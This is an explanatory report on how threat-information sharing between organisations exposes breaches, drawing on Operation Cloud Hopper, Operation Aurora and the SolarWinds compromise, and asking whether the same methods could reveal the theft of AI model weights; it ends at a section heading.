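# How threat-information sharing between organisations reveals breaches, and whether it could reveal the theft of AI model weights

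## How one organisation's findings can reveal a breach at another

In threat-information sharing, organisations exchange facts about cyberattacks, such as the internet addresses attackers use, the files they leave behind, and how they work once inside a network. Most of this sharing is meant to stop an attack on one company from succeeding at the next. But a security team can also search its own records for traces that another victim found, and sometimes it discovers a break-in from months ago that it had missed. Matching traces between victims in this way is called cross-victim correlation.

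Comparing traces between organisations matters to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a spy could copy their model weights without their noticing. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and they are a developer's most valuable asset. These few competing companies might discover such a theft this way, but only if they can meet the method's requirements.

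A careful intruder can leave very little evidence at any one victim. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), some groups keep their access for more than a year, often by logging in with legitimate credentials instead of planting custom malware, and by using tools already built into the victim's systems. All of this can look normal to the victim. But intruders save themselves work by sending commands from the same server, installing the same program or following the same sequence of steps at several victims, and nobody can see that repetition from inside one network.

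Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, also counted how victims first learned of the intrusions it investigated in 2025. In 52% of cases the victim found the first evidence itself, in 34% an outside party told the victim, and in 14% the attackers did. Outside parties told the victim in only 15% of ransomware cases, so their share of the other cases must have been higher than 34%. The figures do not separate warnings that came from matching two victims' traces from other warnings, and they leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered.

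### From a first detection to a second victim

Sharing findings can reveal a breach only after someone has noticed something. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes intruders who run malware in the memory of routers and similar network appliances. These devices have little storage and cannot run the usual security software, so investigators may find almost nothing on them that confirms an intruder's presence. If every victim misses the intruder, someone outside has to discover the breach.

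After a victim finds an intrusion, its analysts turn the evidence into something other organisations can search for. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines indicators as technical traces which suggest that an attack is imminent or under way, or that a compromise may already have occurred. Examples include the address of a server from which attackers send commands, a domain name, the subject line of a malicious email, and a file hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The handbook separately lists the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning behaviour such as a preference for a certain tool or order of operations. A computer can look for an indicator in seconds, but an attacker who uses a separate server for each victim leaves no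 common address to find. Behaviour is harder for attackers to change, but it is also harder to search for, because honest administrators do many of the same things. Analysts can extract nothing if the intruder has erased the evidence, and Mandiant's investigators met attackers who had cleared system logs and disguised their changes to files.

The victim then has to decide to tell someone. Executives and lawyers may forbid it or remove the technical detail. They may be more inclined to do so since the US information-sharing law of 2015, which limits liability for sharing, lapsed in September 2025 and, according to APPA's *Grid Security Issue Brief*, was restored only until 30 September 2026. There are also good security reasons to hesitate. Johnson and colleagues point out that logs can reveal how an organisation detects intruders, and that a leak can spoil an ongoing investigation. They suggest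 removing the victim's own addresses before sending a report, separating the indicators from the account of how analysts obtained them, and agreeing on the terms of sharing before any incident. A victim may also report anonymously. This lowers the risk to its reputation, but recipients trust an unknown source less and cannot tell whether two anonymous reports come from the same victim, which makes it harder to count the victims of a campaign.

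Organisations can send findings by email or through a web portal, and larger recipients take automated feeds. Delivery can still fail when the recipient's tools cannot read the sender's format, or when a feed carries more indicators than the staff can process. Some government material is classified, and the people who would search the recipient's systems lack the clearance to read it.

The recipient checks where the indicator came from, decides how urgent it is, and searches its stored logs for it. This is called retrospective search, and it is limited by how long the organisation keeps its logs. If a machine contacted the attacker's server on day *c*, the team searches on day *s*, and the organisation keeps logs for *L* days, the search can find that contact only when *s* − *c* ≤ *L*. Mandiant reports that intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, went undetected for 393 days on average,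 while 90 days is a standard period for keeping logs. A team that searches on day 393 has no logs from the first 303 days. If the intruder still uses the same server, the team will find a recent entry, but it cannot recover how the intruder got in or what left the network early on. If the intruder left or moved to another server before the surviving logs begin, the search returns nothing, and the team may wrongly conclude that nobody broke in.

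A match still proves little, because hosting companies rent the same address to one customer after another, and sometimes to many at once. Johnson and colleagues warn that a lone indicator may be ambiguous until analysts combine it with other information. So the team has to examine the machine itself to find out which program opened the connection, under which account, and what else happened that day. That may no longer be possible if someone has since wiped and reused the machine.

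The recipient should then tell the sharer what it found, including any errors in the original indicator. Johnson and colleagues recommend a standing channel for such replies, but observe that many organisations use indicators without publishing any. Without a reply, the first victim does not know there is a second, and it never receives the new traces that would let it search again.

### An invented example

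In a made-up example, an analyst at firm A notices on 10 September that a file server connects to the same outside address at 2:10 every night. Her team examines the server, discovers a program that nobody at A installed, and finds the address in its settings. A's logs show that the program first contacted the address in February. A sends firm B a short note that gives the address, the nightly timing and the February date, but doesn't name the server.

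B's team searches its firewall logs on 14 September and finds one match, a four-minute connection from a test machine to that address on 12 March. Nobody at B had investigated the connection because it looked like ordinary encrypted web traffic and the address was on no warning list. According to A's note, the attacker started using the address in February. If the attacker had started only in June, the March connection would more probably have involved an earlier tenant of the same server.

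B keeps its logs for a year. With 90 days of logs its search would have reached back to 16 June and found nothing.

Four minutes of traffic might still be innocent, so B's analysts examine the test machine. They find a scheduled task created on 12 March and an account that later logged in to two other computers. One of those computers contacted a second unfamiliar address until July. B sends that address to A, which searches for it and finds an infected laptop that its first investigation had missed.

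### Four routes between victims

In the example, A wrote directly to B. Peers can do this quickly and in detail if the first victim can guess whom to write to. Johnson and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company finds malicious emails addressed to its accounting staff and learns that all the recipients attended the same conference six months earlier. Its security team uses the attendee list to guess which other firms might be affected, and contacts them and the organisers. They share email headers, attachments and links on a call, and the other firms search their mail and traffic logs for compromised machines. Business partners with connected networks have an even clearer reason to contact each other, because strange traffic at one may come from a compromised server at the other.

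An organisation can share its findings through a sector body without having to guess which others need them. In many industries this body is an ISAC, an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which collects threat information from and for its members, analyses it and sends it out. Most ISACs are nonprofits set up by the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, some as early as 1999. The National Council of ISACs, formed in 2003, now comprises 28 organisations. Most centres take incident reports and issue warnings around the clock, and the National Council lists daily and weekly calls between their operations centres, daily reports and requests for information. A member might post a malware sample to its ISAC's forum, and a better-equipped member might reply with an analysis that includes the addresses of the attacker's other servers.

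Much of what an ISAC sends concerns exposure rather than confirmed breaches. Health-ISAC sent over 1,300 targeted alerts in 2025 about risks such as compromised credentials and servers open to the internet. The electricity sector's centre, E-ISAC, has a programme with the US Department of Energy in which participating companies install devices that collect data from their networks, and in return they receive threat intelligence (E-ISAC, 2026). Ball (2025), testifying to Congress for the centre, said the programme reaches companies that serve over 90% of US electricity customers. With data from so many networks in one place, analysts can look for a repeated trace without waiting for a member to notice it first.

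Hubs, meaning suppliers or platforms with connections to many organisations, also have this strength, as do security vendors, whose products collect records (telemetry) from customers' systems. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a large retailer that loses millions of card numbers and does not notice for several weeks. The credit card companies, investigating a rash of fraud, see that the affected cards were all used at this retailer, and they tell the retailer and the police. The breach is discovered even though the retailer has detected nothing and shared nothing. However, a hub has to look at its records with the right question in mind and be willing to warn the victim privately (victim notification). It cannot see what happens outside its own service.

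Governments can learn of a victim from evidence that no company holds. In another of the guide's scenarios, a US government response team hears from several independent sources that a foreign actor controls some servers in the United States. The team identifies the companies under attack, most of them in aviation, and gives them indicators. The companies use these to find attacks and report new indicators, which the team passes to other firms after removing their names. The usual obstacle is secrecy, because an agency may know of an attack only through a source it wants to protect. Governments also keep standing forums with industry. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has created a set of councils for this purpose, including one type for industries that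 fit none of the traditional sectors.

Agencies publish joint advisories to reach victims they cannot identify. A joint advisory is a public warning from several agencies, often from several countries, that lists indicators and describes the attacker's methods. Johnson and colleagues describe security alerts in general as containing a summary and a detailed description with the indicators, the platforms affected, the likely impact, a severity rating, ways to fix or contain the problem, and references. Sector bodies and trade associations then relay the advisory to their members. For example, the American Hospital Association points its members to an advisory in which US and foreign agencies warn that hackers linked to the Chinese government steal sensitive data from critical infrastructure organisations, including healthcare. Attackers can read an advisory too, and may abandon the servers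 it lists. But victims' old logs still contain entries from those servers, so a published address can help uncover a past intrusion even when it is no longer useful for blocking new ones.

### How far a recipient may pass a finding on

Senders use colour labels to control how far an unpublished finding is shared. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains the standard for these labels, the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. Version 2.0 has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

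| Label | Whom the recipient may tell |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Anyone who wants to share information more widely than its Traffic Light Protocol label allows needs the source's explicit permission. The labels are not legally binding, according to CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), so they work only among people who trust one another to follow them.

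Suppose firm A had marked its note to firm B as AMBER. B could search its own logs and warn a client at risk, but it would need A's permission to tell a third firm in the same business, even if it had good reason to think that firm was also a victim. If A had sent the note to an ISAC instead, CISA's guidance would let the ISAC's managers pass it to the members, but the members could not pass it to each other on their own authority. Under AMBER+STRICT, even the managers would need A's consent. CISA does allow an agency holding such a document to use the information to protect outside organisations, as long as it does not share the document with them.

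A sender can add its own conditions. Johnson and colleagues mention material marked as under investigation, where recipients must not even look up a suspect domain name because the attacker might notice the query. They suggest that senders relax such markings once they are no longer needed. Until A relaxes its marking, the third firm may keep losing data.

### Why a theft of model weights can go unnoticed

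Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well, and the weights are the numbers that result. Whoever copies them can run the model on their own computers, outside the developer's control. (Distillation is something else: it means training a new model on an existing model's outputs, which copies abilities without taking the weights.)

Stealing model weights means copying a file, so the developer still has its own copy and its service runs as before. Victims of other thefts often learn of them from the consequences. In the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, the attackers themselves informed the victim 44% of the time, and when criminals use stolen card numbers, card companies can link the fraud to the shop they were stolen from. But a government or company using a stolen model in private has no reason to contact its owner, and running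 the copy leaves no trace on the owner's systems.

The thief has to get in and move the file out. A model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight. In Mandiant's 2025 cases the median espionage intrusion went undetected for 122 days, and moving a terabyte evenly over that time would take about eight gigabytes a day. A developer might well catch this if it closely watches what leaves the machines holding its weights, but could easily miss it if it watches only its network as a whole. Either way, the evidence would consist of logins, connections and server addresses, like the traces firm A found on its file server. A second company could match them only if the thief had left the same traces there.

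## Operation Cloud Hopper and the service providers that led to their customers

The attackers in Operation Cloud Hopper left matching traces at many companies because they reached them through the same few managed service providers, which are firms that run other organisations' computer systems remotely. A provider may supply the servers and storage, maintain the network and staff the helpdesk. To do this, it needs administrator accounts on its customers' networks, which can be used to read most files, create accounts and install programs. A large provider may hold such accounts at hundreds of customers, so a thief with its staff's passwords can enter one network after another as if he worked there.

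Security firms use the name APT10 (Advanced Persistent Threat 10) for the group behind the campaign. The US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2018) alleges that two of the group's members worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the local bureau of China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. The Chinese government denies any involvement.

### From the provider to the customer and back

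APT10 often began by emailing a provider's employees to trick them into giving away a password or installing malware. *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, 2019), a Reuters investigation, reports that the intruders then searched the provider's network for customer data and for jump servers, the computers that connect it to its customers' systems. With stolen administrator passwords, they could open remote sessions on a customer's computers, as a technician would. Prosecutors allege that APT10 took over machines this way before installing any malware on them, so an antivirus scan at that stage would have found nothing.

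*Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017), the joint report by PwC and BAE Systems that made the campaign public, describes what the intruders did next. They mapped the network with ordinary Windows tools and installed malware both on important servers and on minor support machines that were less likely to attract an administrator's attention. They also made mistakes. One intruder spent more than an hour trying to get malware to connect out from a machine with no internet access, and then deleted all of it.

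The intruders compressed the files they wanted into archives, often in the Recycle Bin, and in many cases copied the archives to the provider's network or another victim's before sending them to their own servers. A customer that watched its internet traffic for unfamiliar addresses would have seen only a transfer to its own IT supplier. *Ghosts in the Clouds*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Barry and Volz, 2019), reports that one firm found stolen data from at least five other companies on its systems. According to the US Department of Justice, APT10 usually deleted the stolen files from the machines it had used, which made it hard to establish what it had taken.

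Reaching customers through their service providers split the evidence between companies. The customer had records of logins from its provider, but these looked like maintenance. The provider might have records of data arriving from that customer and leaving for an unknown server. Someone who could compare both sets of records had a much better chance of recognising a theft.

### How investigators connected the cases

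In early 2016 a team at the consulting firm PwC in London, led by Kris McConkey, was auditing the security of an international consulting firm when it detected a large attack. Barry and Volz write that the team first took this for an oddity, because the intruders had come in through a cloud supplier. Then it saw the same pattern at other clients. But PwC and BAE Systems say they began working with victims of the campaign in late 2016. The later date may be when they began to treat the cases as one campaign.

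PwC could make the comparison because several victims had hired it, but nondisclosure agreements kept it from telling one client about another. In 2019, McConkey still would not name the companies or their providers to the Journal.

The defence company BAE Systems also has a team that tracks hacking groups, and it had been investigating the same intrusions. The two firms shared their findings through an incident-response scheme they both belonged to, run by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Every victim that BAE Systems (2017) had identified was either a provider of managed or cloud services or a customer of one, and the intruders were moving in both directions between providers and customers. Investigators who found an infected customer therefore had reason to examine its provider, and they knew to check the customers of any infected provider.

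The investigators still had to show that the cases belonged to one attacker. Most of the malware found its command servers through domain names hosted with dynamic DNS services, which let the owner of a name quickly point it to a different internet address. APT10 could therefore change servers without altering the malware on its victims' machines, so blocking one address gave a company little protection. But shared addresses could link the cases. If malware at one victim contacts name X, malware at another contacts name Y, and both names pointed to the same address in the same week, one operator probably controls both. BAE Systems found many such overlaps, and one chain of them led from a recent server back to domains that the security firm FireEye had exposed in 2014.

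Several China-based groups used a program called PlugX, so two victims who both found this malware did not necessarily have the same intruder. RedLeaves, a newer backdoor, was more distinctive. CISA's *Intrusions Affecting Multiple Victims Across Multiple Sectors* (2017), a US alert about the campaign, reported that each RedLeaves sample created two named markers in a computer's memory. One name varied between samples, but the other appeared to stay the same. A team that searched for the constant name could recognise the program at a second victim even if the file hash was different.

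PwC and BAE Systems also compared how the attackers had registered their domains. In a parallel campaign against Japanese organisations, APT10 had registered each domain under a different invented American name and street address. Six of these domains still used the same name server, a machine that other computers use to find a domain. Some of the Japanese campaign's domains also shared IP addresses with the servers used against the providers, which linked the two campaigns.

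The analysts also looked at the attackers' working hours. Converted to Chinese time, the registration times matched an office day with a two-hour break at noon. The build times of most of the malware fitted a similar day, as did most of the intruders' live activity on victims' networks. The build times of one program, ChChes, did not fit, and the two firms suggested that its developer had disguised them or had written the program as a side project. Working hours are weak evidence for linking two victims, since many unrelated people share a time zone and a programmer can set a computer's clock to the wrong time. They are better evidence of where the attackers were. PwC and BAE Systems put the probability that the attacker was APT10 at more than 90%, and the probability that APT10 was based in China at 76 to 90%.

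### Telling the victims

Before publishing, the two firms worked with the NCSC to notify providers, the victims they knew about and agencies in other countries. They also gave the NCSC their indicators to distribute. The firms present the discovery as their own research, but the NCSC's *Advice on managing enterprise security published after major cyber campaign detected* (2017) credits a collaboration of several organisations led by the agency.

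Security firms, providers and dozens of victims were by then working together to remove the intruders. According to Barry and Volz, the defenders put false entries in victims' calendars to suggest that IT executives would be away for a weekend. Then, outside APT10's usual hours, they shut down the stolen accounts and isolated the infected servers. The operation depended on secrecy, because an intruder who expects to lose one account can prepare another. But APT10 soon returned with new targets.

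PwC and BAE Systems published their report on 4 April 2017. Two days later NCSC New Zealand (2017) told organisations to search their networks for the report's indicators. CISA combined indicators from the report with others from the British agency, FireEye, Japan's national response team and several more security firms. The US Department of Justice alleges that APT10 began using new malware variants and domains shortly after the April report, which left the published indicators useful mainly for searching old logs.

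A customer that searched its own logs could still miss the theft. If the intruder had logged in with the provider's password and sent the data out through the provider, contact with the listed servers might appear only in the provider's logs. CISA therefore told organisations to check with their providers as well, and the NCSC told customers to ask their provider whether and how the attacks had affected them. Customers still depended on what their provider chose to tell them.

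### How many providers and customers

In December 2018 US prosecutors unsealed charges against two alleged members of APT10, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. They alleged that the group had registered about 1,300 domains for the campaign against service providers and had reached companies in at least 12 countries. They listed 14 victims by industry but not by name, including a global bank, a mining company and a biotechnology company. The same document also lists more than 45 technology companies and government agencies, but these belong to a separate campaign that began in 2006. These are allegations, and both men were still at large a year later.

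Stubbs and colleagues named eight providers in June 2019: Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), IBM, Fujitsu, Tata Consultancy Services, NTT Data, Dimension Data, Computer Sciences Corporation and DXC Technology. These overlap, because DXC was formed in 2017 from Computer Sciences Corporation and HPE's services business. They also named seven of HPE's customers in connection with the attacks, including the telecoms manufacturer Ericsson, the travel-booking company Sabre and the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls, which makes submarines for the US Navy.

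Six months later Barry and Volz counted at least a dozen breached providers. They also identified hundreds of companies that were at risk because they did business with one of these providers. One such company, the insurer Allianz, said it had found no evidence of APT10 in its systems. Nobody has published a full count of the customers that APT10 entered. Making one may be impossible because HPE had hundreds of customers, many of the infected machines served several of them at once, and the intruders at Ericsson had altered logs and deleted files.

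### What HPE knew and what its customers heard

HPE's case is the best documented, because Stubbs and colleagues obtained internal records and spoke to former employees. Being a hub did not help the company notice the break-in quickly. Its predecessor, Hewlett Packard, first found malicious code on a server in 2012, and outside experts then found infections dating back to January 2010. In 2015 the FBI told the company about infected computers that were communicating with an outside server, and the company merged three existing investigations into one. A presentation to executives in late 2016 put the number of compromised systems at up to 224, including 102 that were due to move to DXC.

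Once it was looking, though, HPE could trace intrusions across several customers, which none of those customers could do. By mid-2017 its managers had a chart of separate investigations for Ericsson, the Finnish engineering group Valmet, the Brazilian mining company Vale, the Swedish manufacturer SKF and the Swiss agricultural company Syngenta, each under a code name. Ericsson had worked out in September 2016 that its intruders were coming in through a connection to HPE, but it could not tell from its own network which other HPE customers had the same problem.

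HPE did warn some customers. In early 2017 its analysts saw computers at a subsidiary of Huntington Ingalls connecting to a server that APT10 controlled, and HPE staff privately briefed the shipbuilder's executives. Huntington Ingalls says it is confident that there was no breach of its data through HPE or DXC. American Airlines told the Journal that HPE had notified it of an incident in 2015, and that the airline had found no evidence that its own systems or data were compromised.

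Sabre seems to have been told less. In 2015 investigators found at least four machines dedicated to Sabre sending large amounts of data to an outside server. Two former HPE employees told Reuters that managers gave HPE's investigators access only grudgingly and warned them against telling Sabre everything. Sabre says its investigation found no loss of traveller data, but it would not comment on other data. In 2016 HPE's lawyers ordered staff on another investigation, called White Wolf, not to discuss the project or its effect on HPE with anyone outside the team. HPE says it worked diligently to protect its customers.

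Barry and Volz found that HPE told other customers they were clear while the hackers were re-entering their networks unseen. People familiar with the case said that APT10 had gained access to HPE's incident-response team and watched it clean the systems. HPE may have believed what it told those customers, but a false all-clear can still do more harm than saying nothing, because it gives a customer a reason to stop searching while its logs are expiring.

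### Why a provider says little

Stubbs and colleagues conclude that providers withheld information because they feared legal liability and bad publicity. In April 2017 the law firm Bird & Bird, in an article also titled *Operation Cloud Hopper*, explained how contracts made it easier to withhold it. Many contracts required a provider to notify its customers of a breach, but often only after the provider had identified one. A published warning about APT10 did not oblige the provider to investigate. Such a clause discourages investigation, because a provider that looks for a breach may find one and have to notify its customers.

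A broader clause could require notification whenever the provider had reason to suspect a breach, and the lawyers thought the PwC and BAE Systems report was arguably reason enough. Without such a clause, a customer could try to argue that good industry practice required an investigation. It might also have relied on the stricter duties that European data-protection law was about to impose, but those duties concern personal data, and APT10 was also after trade secrets. A customer that wanted to leave its provider because of a breach usually had to show that the provider had clearly broken the contract, and the provider held much of the evidence.

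The providers had better reasons for some of their silence. Investigators needed secrecy while they prepared to remove the intruders, and a warning to hundreds of customers could easily have leaked. When several customers share a machine, a full account to one may also expose another's data. Providers also often did not know what the intruders had taken. These reasons justify delaying a warning or omitting its details, but not withholding a finding from the customer it concerns after the intruders have been removed.

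Jeanette Manfra, then a senior cybersecurity official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Reuters that her department had asked providers to notify their customers but could not force them to. Barry and Volz report that some providers became more cooperative under pressure from Western governments, and that the department was working to change federal contracts to require providers to assist future investigations. Private customers have to negotiate their own terms, and Bird & Bird warned that providers of standardised services rarely agree to change theirs. A frontier developer that keeps its model weights on a rented cloud platform would be in the same position, unless its contract already gave it access to the platform's logs and a right to be told about suspected breaches.

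## Google in 2010 and FireEye in 2020, two victims whose disclosures exposed others

The customers in Operation Cloud Hopper depended on their service providers for news of a breach, and often heard little. Within weeks of noticing that spies had broken into their networks, Google (in January 2010) and the security company FireEye (in December 2020) announced it publicly. Other organisations then discovered or admitted that the same attackers had targeted them. But Google had also looked inside a server that the attackers used against dozens of companies, and FireEye had found malicious code in a program that thousands of organisations ran. Because this evidence reached beyond the two companies' own breaches, the publicity may deserve less credit than it usually gets for exposing the others.

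### Operation Aurora

Operation Aurora was a series of intrusions into Google and dozens of other companies in the second half of 2009, which US officials and security researchers linked to China. Google had recently installed new alarms across its network, and they went off so often that staff usually blamed a colleague's mistake. Literary Hub's *Unmasking the Hackers and Cyber Spies Who Breached Google*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Nicole Perlroth, describes how, in mid-December, an intern followed one alarm as it spread from computer to computer. The head of the security team called it the fastest attack they had ever seen.

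Google hired Mandiant, whose investigators went through firewall records, emails and chats and traced the infection back from machine to machine. They found that several employees in the Beijing office had clicked a link in the same three-word chat message. The link led to a website in Taiwan that installed malware through an unfixed flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer.

This explained Google's own breach but revealed no other victim. The New York Times' *After Google's Stand on China, U.S. Treads Lightly* (2010) reports that Google's engineers also gained access to a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was the source of the attacks. On it they saw evidence of attacks on at least 33 other companies, including Adobe, Northrop Grumman and Juniper Networks. That number comes from a government consultant who had spoken with the investigators. Google could thus identify victims without waiting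 for them to search their own logs. Few companies can copy this method, because entering someone else's computer may be illegal, and it reveals other victims only if the attackers used the same machine against several of them.

Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), published on 12 January, reported the theft of the company's intellectual property and said that the attackers had similarly targeted at least twenty other large companies, in fields from finance to chemicals. It named none of them, but said that Google was notifying them and working with the US authorities. Two months later, Google (2010) referred to more than twenty other US companies. This may differ from the consultant's 33 only because Google counted just the cases it was sure of. George Kurtz, then chief technology officer of the security company McAfee, told eWeek that the attackers had broken into at least 30 companies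 and perhaps as many as 100.

Few of these companies ever spoke publicly about the attack. Two days after Google's post, Symantec, Adobe and Juniper told The New York Times that they were investigating whether they had been attacked, while Northrop Grumman and Yahoo declined to comment. Adobe, Juniper, Akamai and Rackspace eventually confirmed that the attackers had targeted them. Morgan Stanley's name came out only in 2011, when someone leaked emails from the security firm HBGary. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, later told a security conference that other companies either had not discovered the attacks or had not wanted to disclose them (Walker, 2022). Outsiders cannot tell which is true of a company that stays silent. It may also have learned of its breach from Google's private warning, cleaned its systems and never mentioned it.

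Evidence from another victim also helped investigators trace the attacks beyond the servers in Taiwan, where the trail had ended for weeks. In February 2010 the Deccan Herald reported that investigators had traced them to a university and a vocational school in China, partly with evidence from a US military contractor that had faced the same attacks. Both schools denied involvement.

### Stolen source code as a precedent for stolen weights

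Google did not specify what the thieves had taken. Silicon UK, citing The New York Times, reported that they had gained control of a repository used by a team of Google's developers. A repository stores a program's source code, the text from which the program is built. Kurtz told eWeek that the attackers had stolen source code from several victims and often targeted repository software such as Perforce, which Google and some of the other companies used.

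They needed to infect very few machines to get there. Kurtz, whose company investigated the attack for several victims, told The Washington Times (2010) that the attackers had picked out engineers and quality-assurance developers with very high levels of access. This was enough, he said in CRN's *RSA* (a report from the security conference of that name), because many companies guarded their financial systems closely but left their repositories open to almost anyone already inside the network.

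Source code is the closest precedent for model weights, since a thief can copy either and leave the original in place. Engineers need access to both for their daily work, so a thief who takes over an engineer's account can reach them without looking suspicious. Google learned of the theft from an alarm that went off while the intruders were still active, and might never have known without it.

Weights may be somewhat easier to protect than source code. Programmers routinely copy source code to their own machines, but a frontier developer can let far fewer people and machines read the full weights. The weights are also so large that a copy is easier to notice while it is being transferred out. But this only helps a developer notice its own loss. The twenty or more companies on Google's list had apparently not warned one another, although many of them had lost, or might have lost, the same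 kind of asset to the same thief.

### What FireEye found

FireEye, which owned Mandiant in 2020, investigated breaches at other companies. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that the first clue was an alert in late November 2020 that a second phone had been registered to receive an employee's login codes. People do this when they buy a new phone, but FireEye's staff asked the employee, who had not registered it, which meant that somebody else was using the account.

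FireEye assigned about 100 people to investigate. They compared their findings with records of the company's investigations over 17 years and soon suspected a foreign intelligence service. Mandia gave the details to the US National Security Agency just before Thanksgiving, according to Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021). He told the public about two weeks later.

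On 8 December FireEye disclosed the breach. The attackers had stolen tools that the company used to test its clients' defences by imitating real hackers. FireEye released more than 500 countermeasures so that others could detect or block these tools. It still did not know how the attackers had got in.

The investigators eventually ran out of other leads. Their earliest trace was on a server running Orion, a network-monitoring program from SolarWinds. Mandia described the search that followed in February 2021, in testimony published in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2022). The Orion update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable. FireEye's analysts had to convert these back into assembly language, a barely readable form of the instructions that a processor runs, and search more than a million lines of it. Mandia called this the last place anyone would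 look for an intrusion.

FireEye found a backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion software, told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day. According to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the malicious code, which it named SUNBURST, was in a component with SolarWinds' digital signature, which customers' computers treated as proof that the file was genuine. The attackers had inserted the code while SolarWinds was building the program, so a check of the company's source code would not have revealed it. Customers who installed updates promptly, as security experts advise, also installed the backdoor. It waited for up to two weeks, then contacted the attackers with traffic that imitated Orion's own. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told senators that substantial evidence pointed to Russia's foreign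 intelligence service.

### How other victims could check

After 13 December, an Orion customer could start by checking whether it had installed one of the altered versions, which SolarWinds had distributed between March and June 2020. It could do this even if its logs had expired. This mattered because the attackers had activated the backdoor at several victims in June and July, too early to appear in 90 days of logs.

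The attackers could have entered the network of any customer with the altered version, but they had not entered most of them. To find out more, a customer could use the detection rules that FireEye published for anyone to download. Some rules described patterns in SUNBURST's files or network traffic, and others could recognise TEARDROP, a program that the attackers had loaded into memory in at least one later-stage intrusion. FireEye found that the attackers routinely removed their backdoors once they could log in with legitimate accounts, so the rules might find no malware even at a seriously compromised customer.

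Outsiders could also identify victims because of how SUNBURST found its command server. It made DNS lookups for long names under a single domain that the attackers controlled. Each name contained an identifier for the infected machine and the encoded name of the victim's internal network. The attackers probably used the network names to choose their targets, since they had no other way to learn, before activating the malware, which of thousands of organisations it had reached.

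The encoding was reversible, so anyone who worked it out and had the lookups could read the names. The lookups had passed through DNS servers whose operators kept records, and researchers collected and published such records. Netresec's *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified*, posted in January 2021, draws on a public collection of more than 35,000 lookups. One infected machine had sent "WincoreW" and later "indows.local". The machine's identifier linked the two pieces, which together gave the network name of a window manufacturer in West Virginia.

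Netresec could also tell which victims the attackers had chosen. An infected machine first sent only the network name and a list of its security software. If the attackers were interested, the machine moved to a second stage, in which it sent a different kind of lookup to get the address of another server that could send it commands. The window manufacturer had reached that stage. Netresec suspects that the attackers mistook "WincoreWindows" for Microsoft.

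The decoded names could also mislead investigators. "nsanet.local" did not belong to the National Security Agency, and a name such as "fox.local" could belong to almost anyone. CRN's *Here Are 24 Reported Victims Of The SolarWinds Hack (So Far)* includes Digital Sense, an Australian company that a Swedish consultancy had named as a target. Digital Sense replied that it did not use SolarWinds. Investigators could use a decoded name as a reason to contact an organisation, which then had to examine its own Orion server.

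FireEye did not name any victims in its report, but it revealed some in its list of indicators, probably unintentionally. The list contained six full lookups. Others decoded them and found that they came from Pima County in Arizona, the internet provider Cox Communications and the security company Qualys. Reuters identified Cox using a decoding script that the security firm Kaspersky had released.

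Around 14 December, Microsoft took control of the domain that SUNBURST contacted, KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported. This gave Microsoft another way to identify victims, because it could see which systems were still trying to reach the domain. Its view was limited because many organisations had already blocked the domain or disconnected Orion. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy also used the domain to trigger a built-in switch that stopped the malware, but this did not remove intruders who had already moved on to other accounts.

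### Who had installed the update and who had lost data

SolarWinds estimated in a filing that 18,000 customers might have installed an altered version of its software. The attackers later exploited only a small fraction of them, though news reports often give 18,000 as the number of victims.

| Group | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Customers using Orion | About 33,000 | SolarWinds' filing, in KrebsOnSecurity |
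| Customers that may have installed an altered version | Fewer than 18,000 | The same filing |
| Microsoft customers singled out and breached, as of December 2020 | Just over 40 | Smith, in CRN |
| Victims seen by Microsoft, as of February 2021 | About 60 | Mandia, in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence transcript |
| Victims known to the US government, as of February 2021 | About 100 | Mandia, in the same transcript |

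CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies* puts the victims at nine US agencies and roughly 100 other organisations, the count usually given in later accounts.

Netresec's analysis supports a number of this size. Netresec estimated that about 99.5% of the installed backdoors never reached the second stage. If 18,000 customers each had one backdoor, the remaining 0.5% would be 90 customers. But according to CRN, Bloomberg reported that the malware at more than 1,000 customers had contacted a second-stage server. The two estimates may rest on different definitions of the second stage. Netresec's estimate has the advantage that others could check it against public data.

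All of these counts have gaps. Microsoft could see an attack only once the intruders reached a customer's cloud services, and Smith told the senators that the attacks had begun on the customers' own servers. None of the 23 network names that Netresec found in the second stage is recognisably FireEye's, although FireEye was certainly a victim. Some lookups must have passed through servers whose records nobody published. The total also includes victims that the attackers reached by other means.

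### Earlier sightings that did not reveal the campaign

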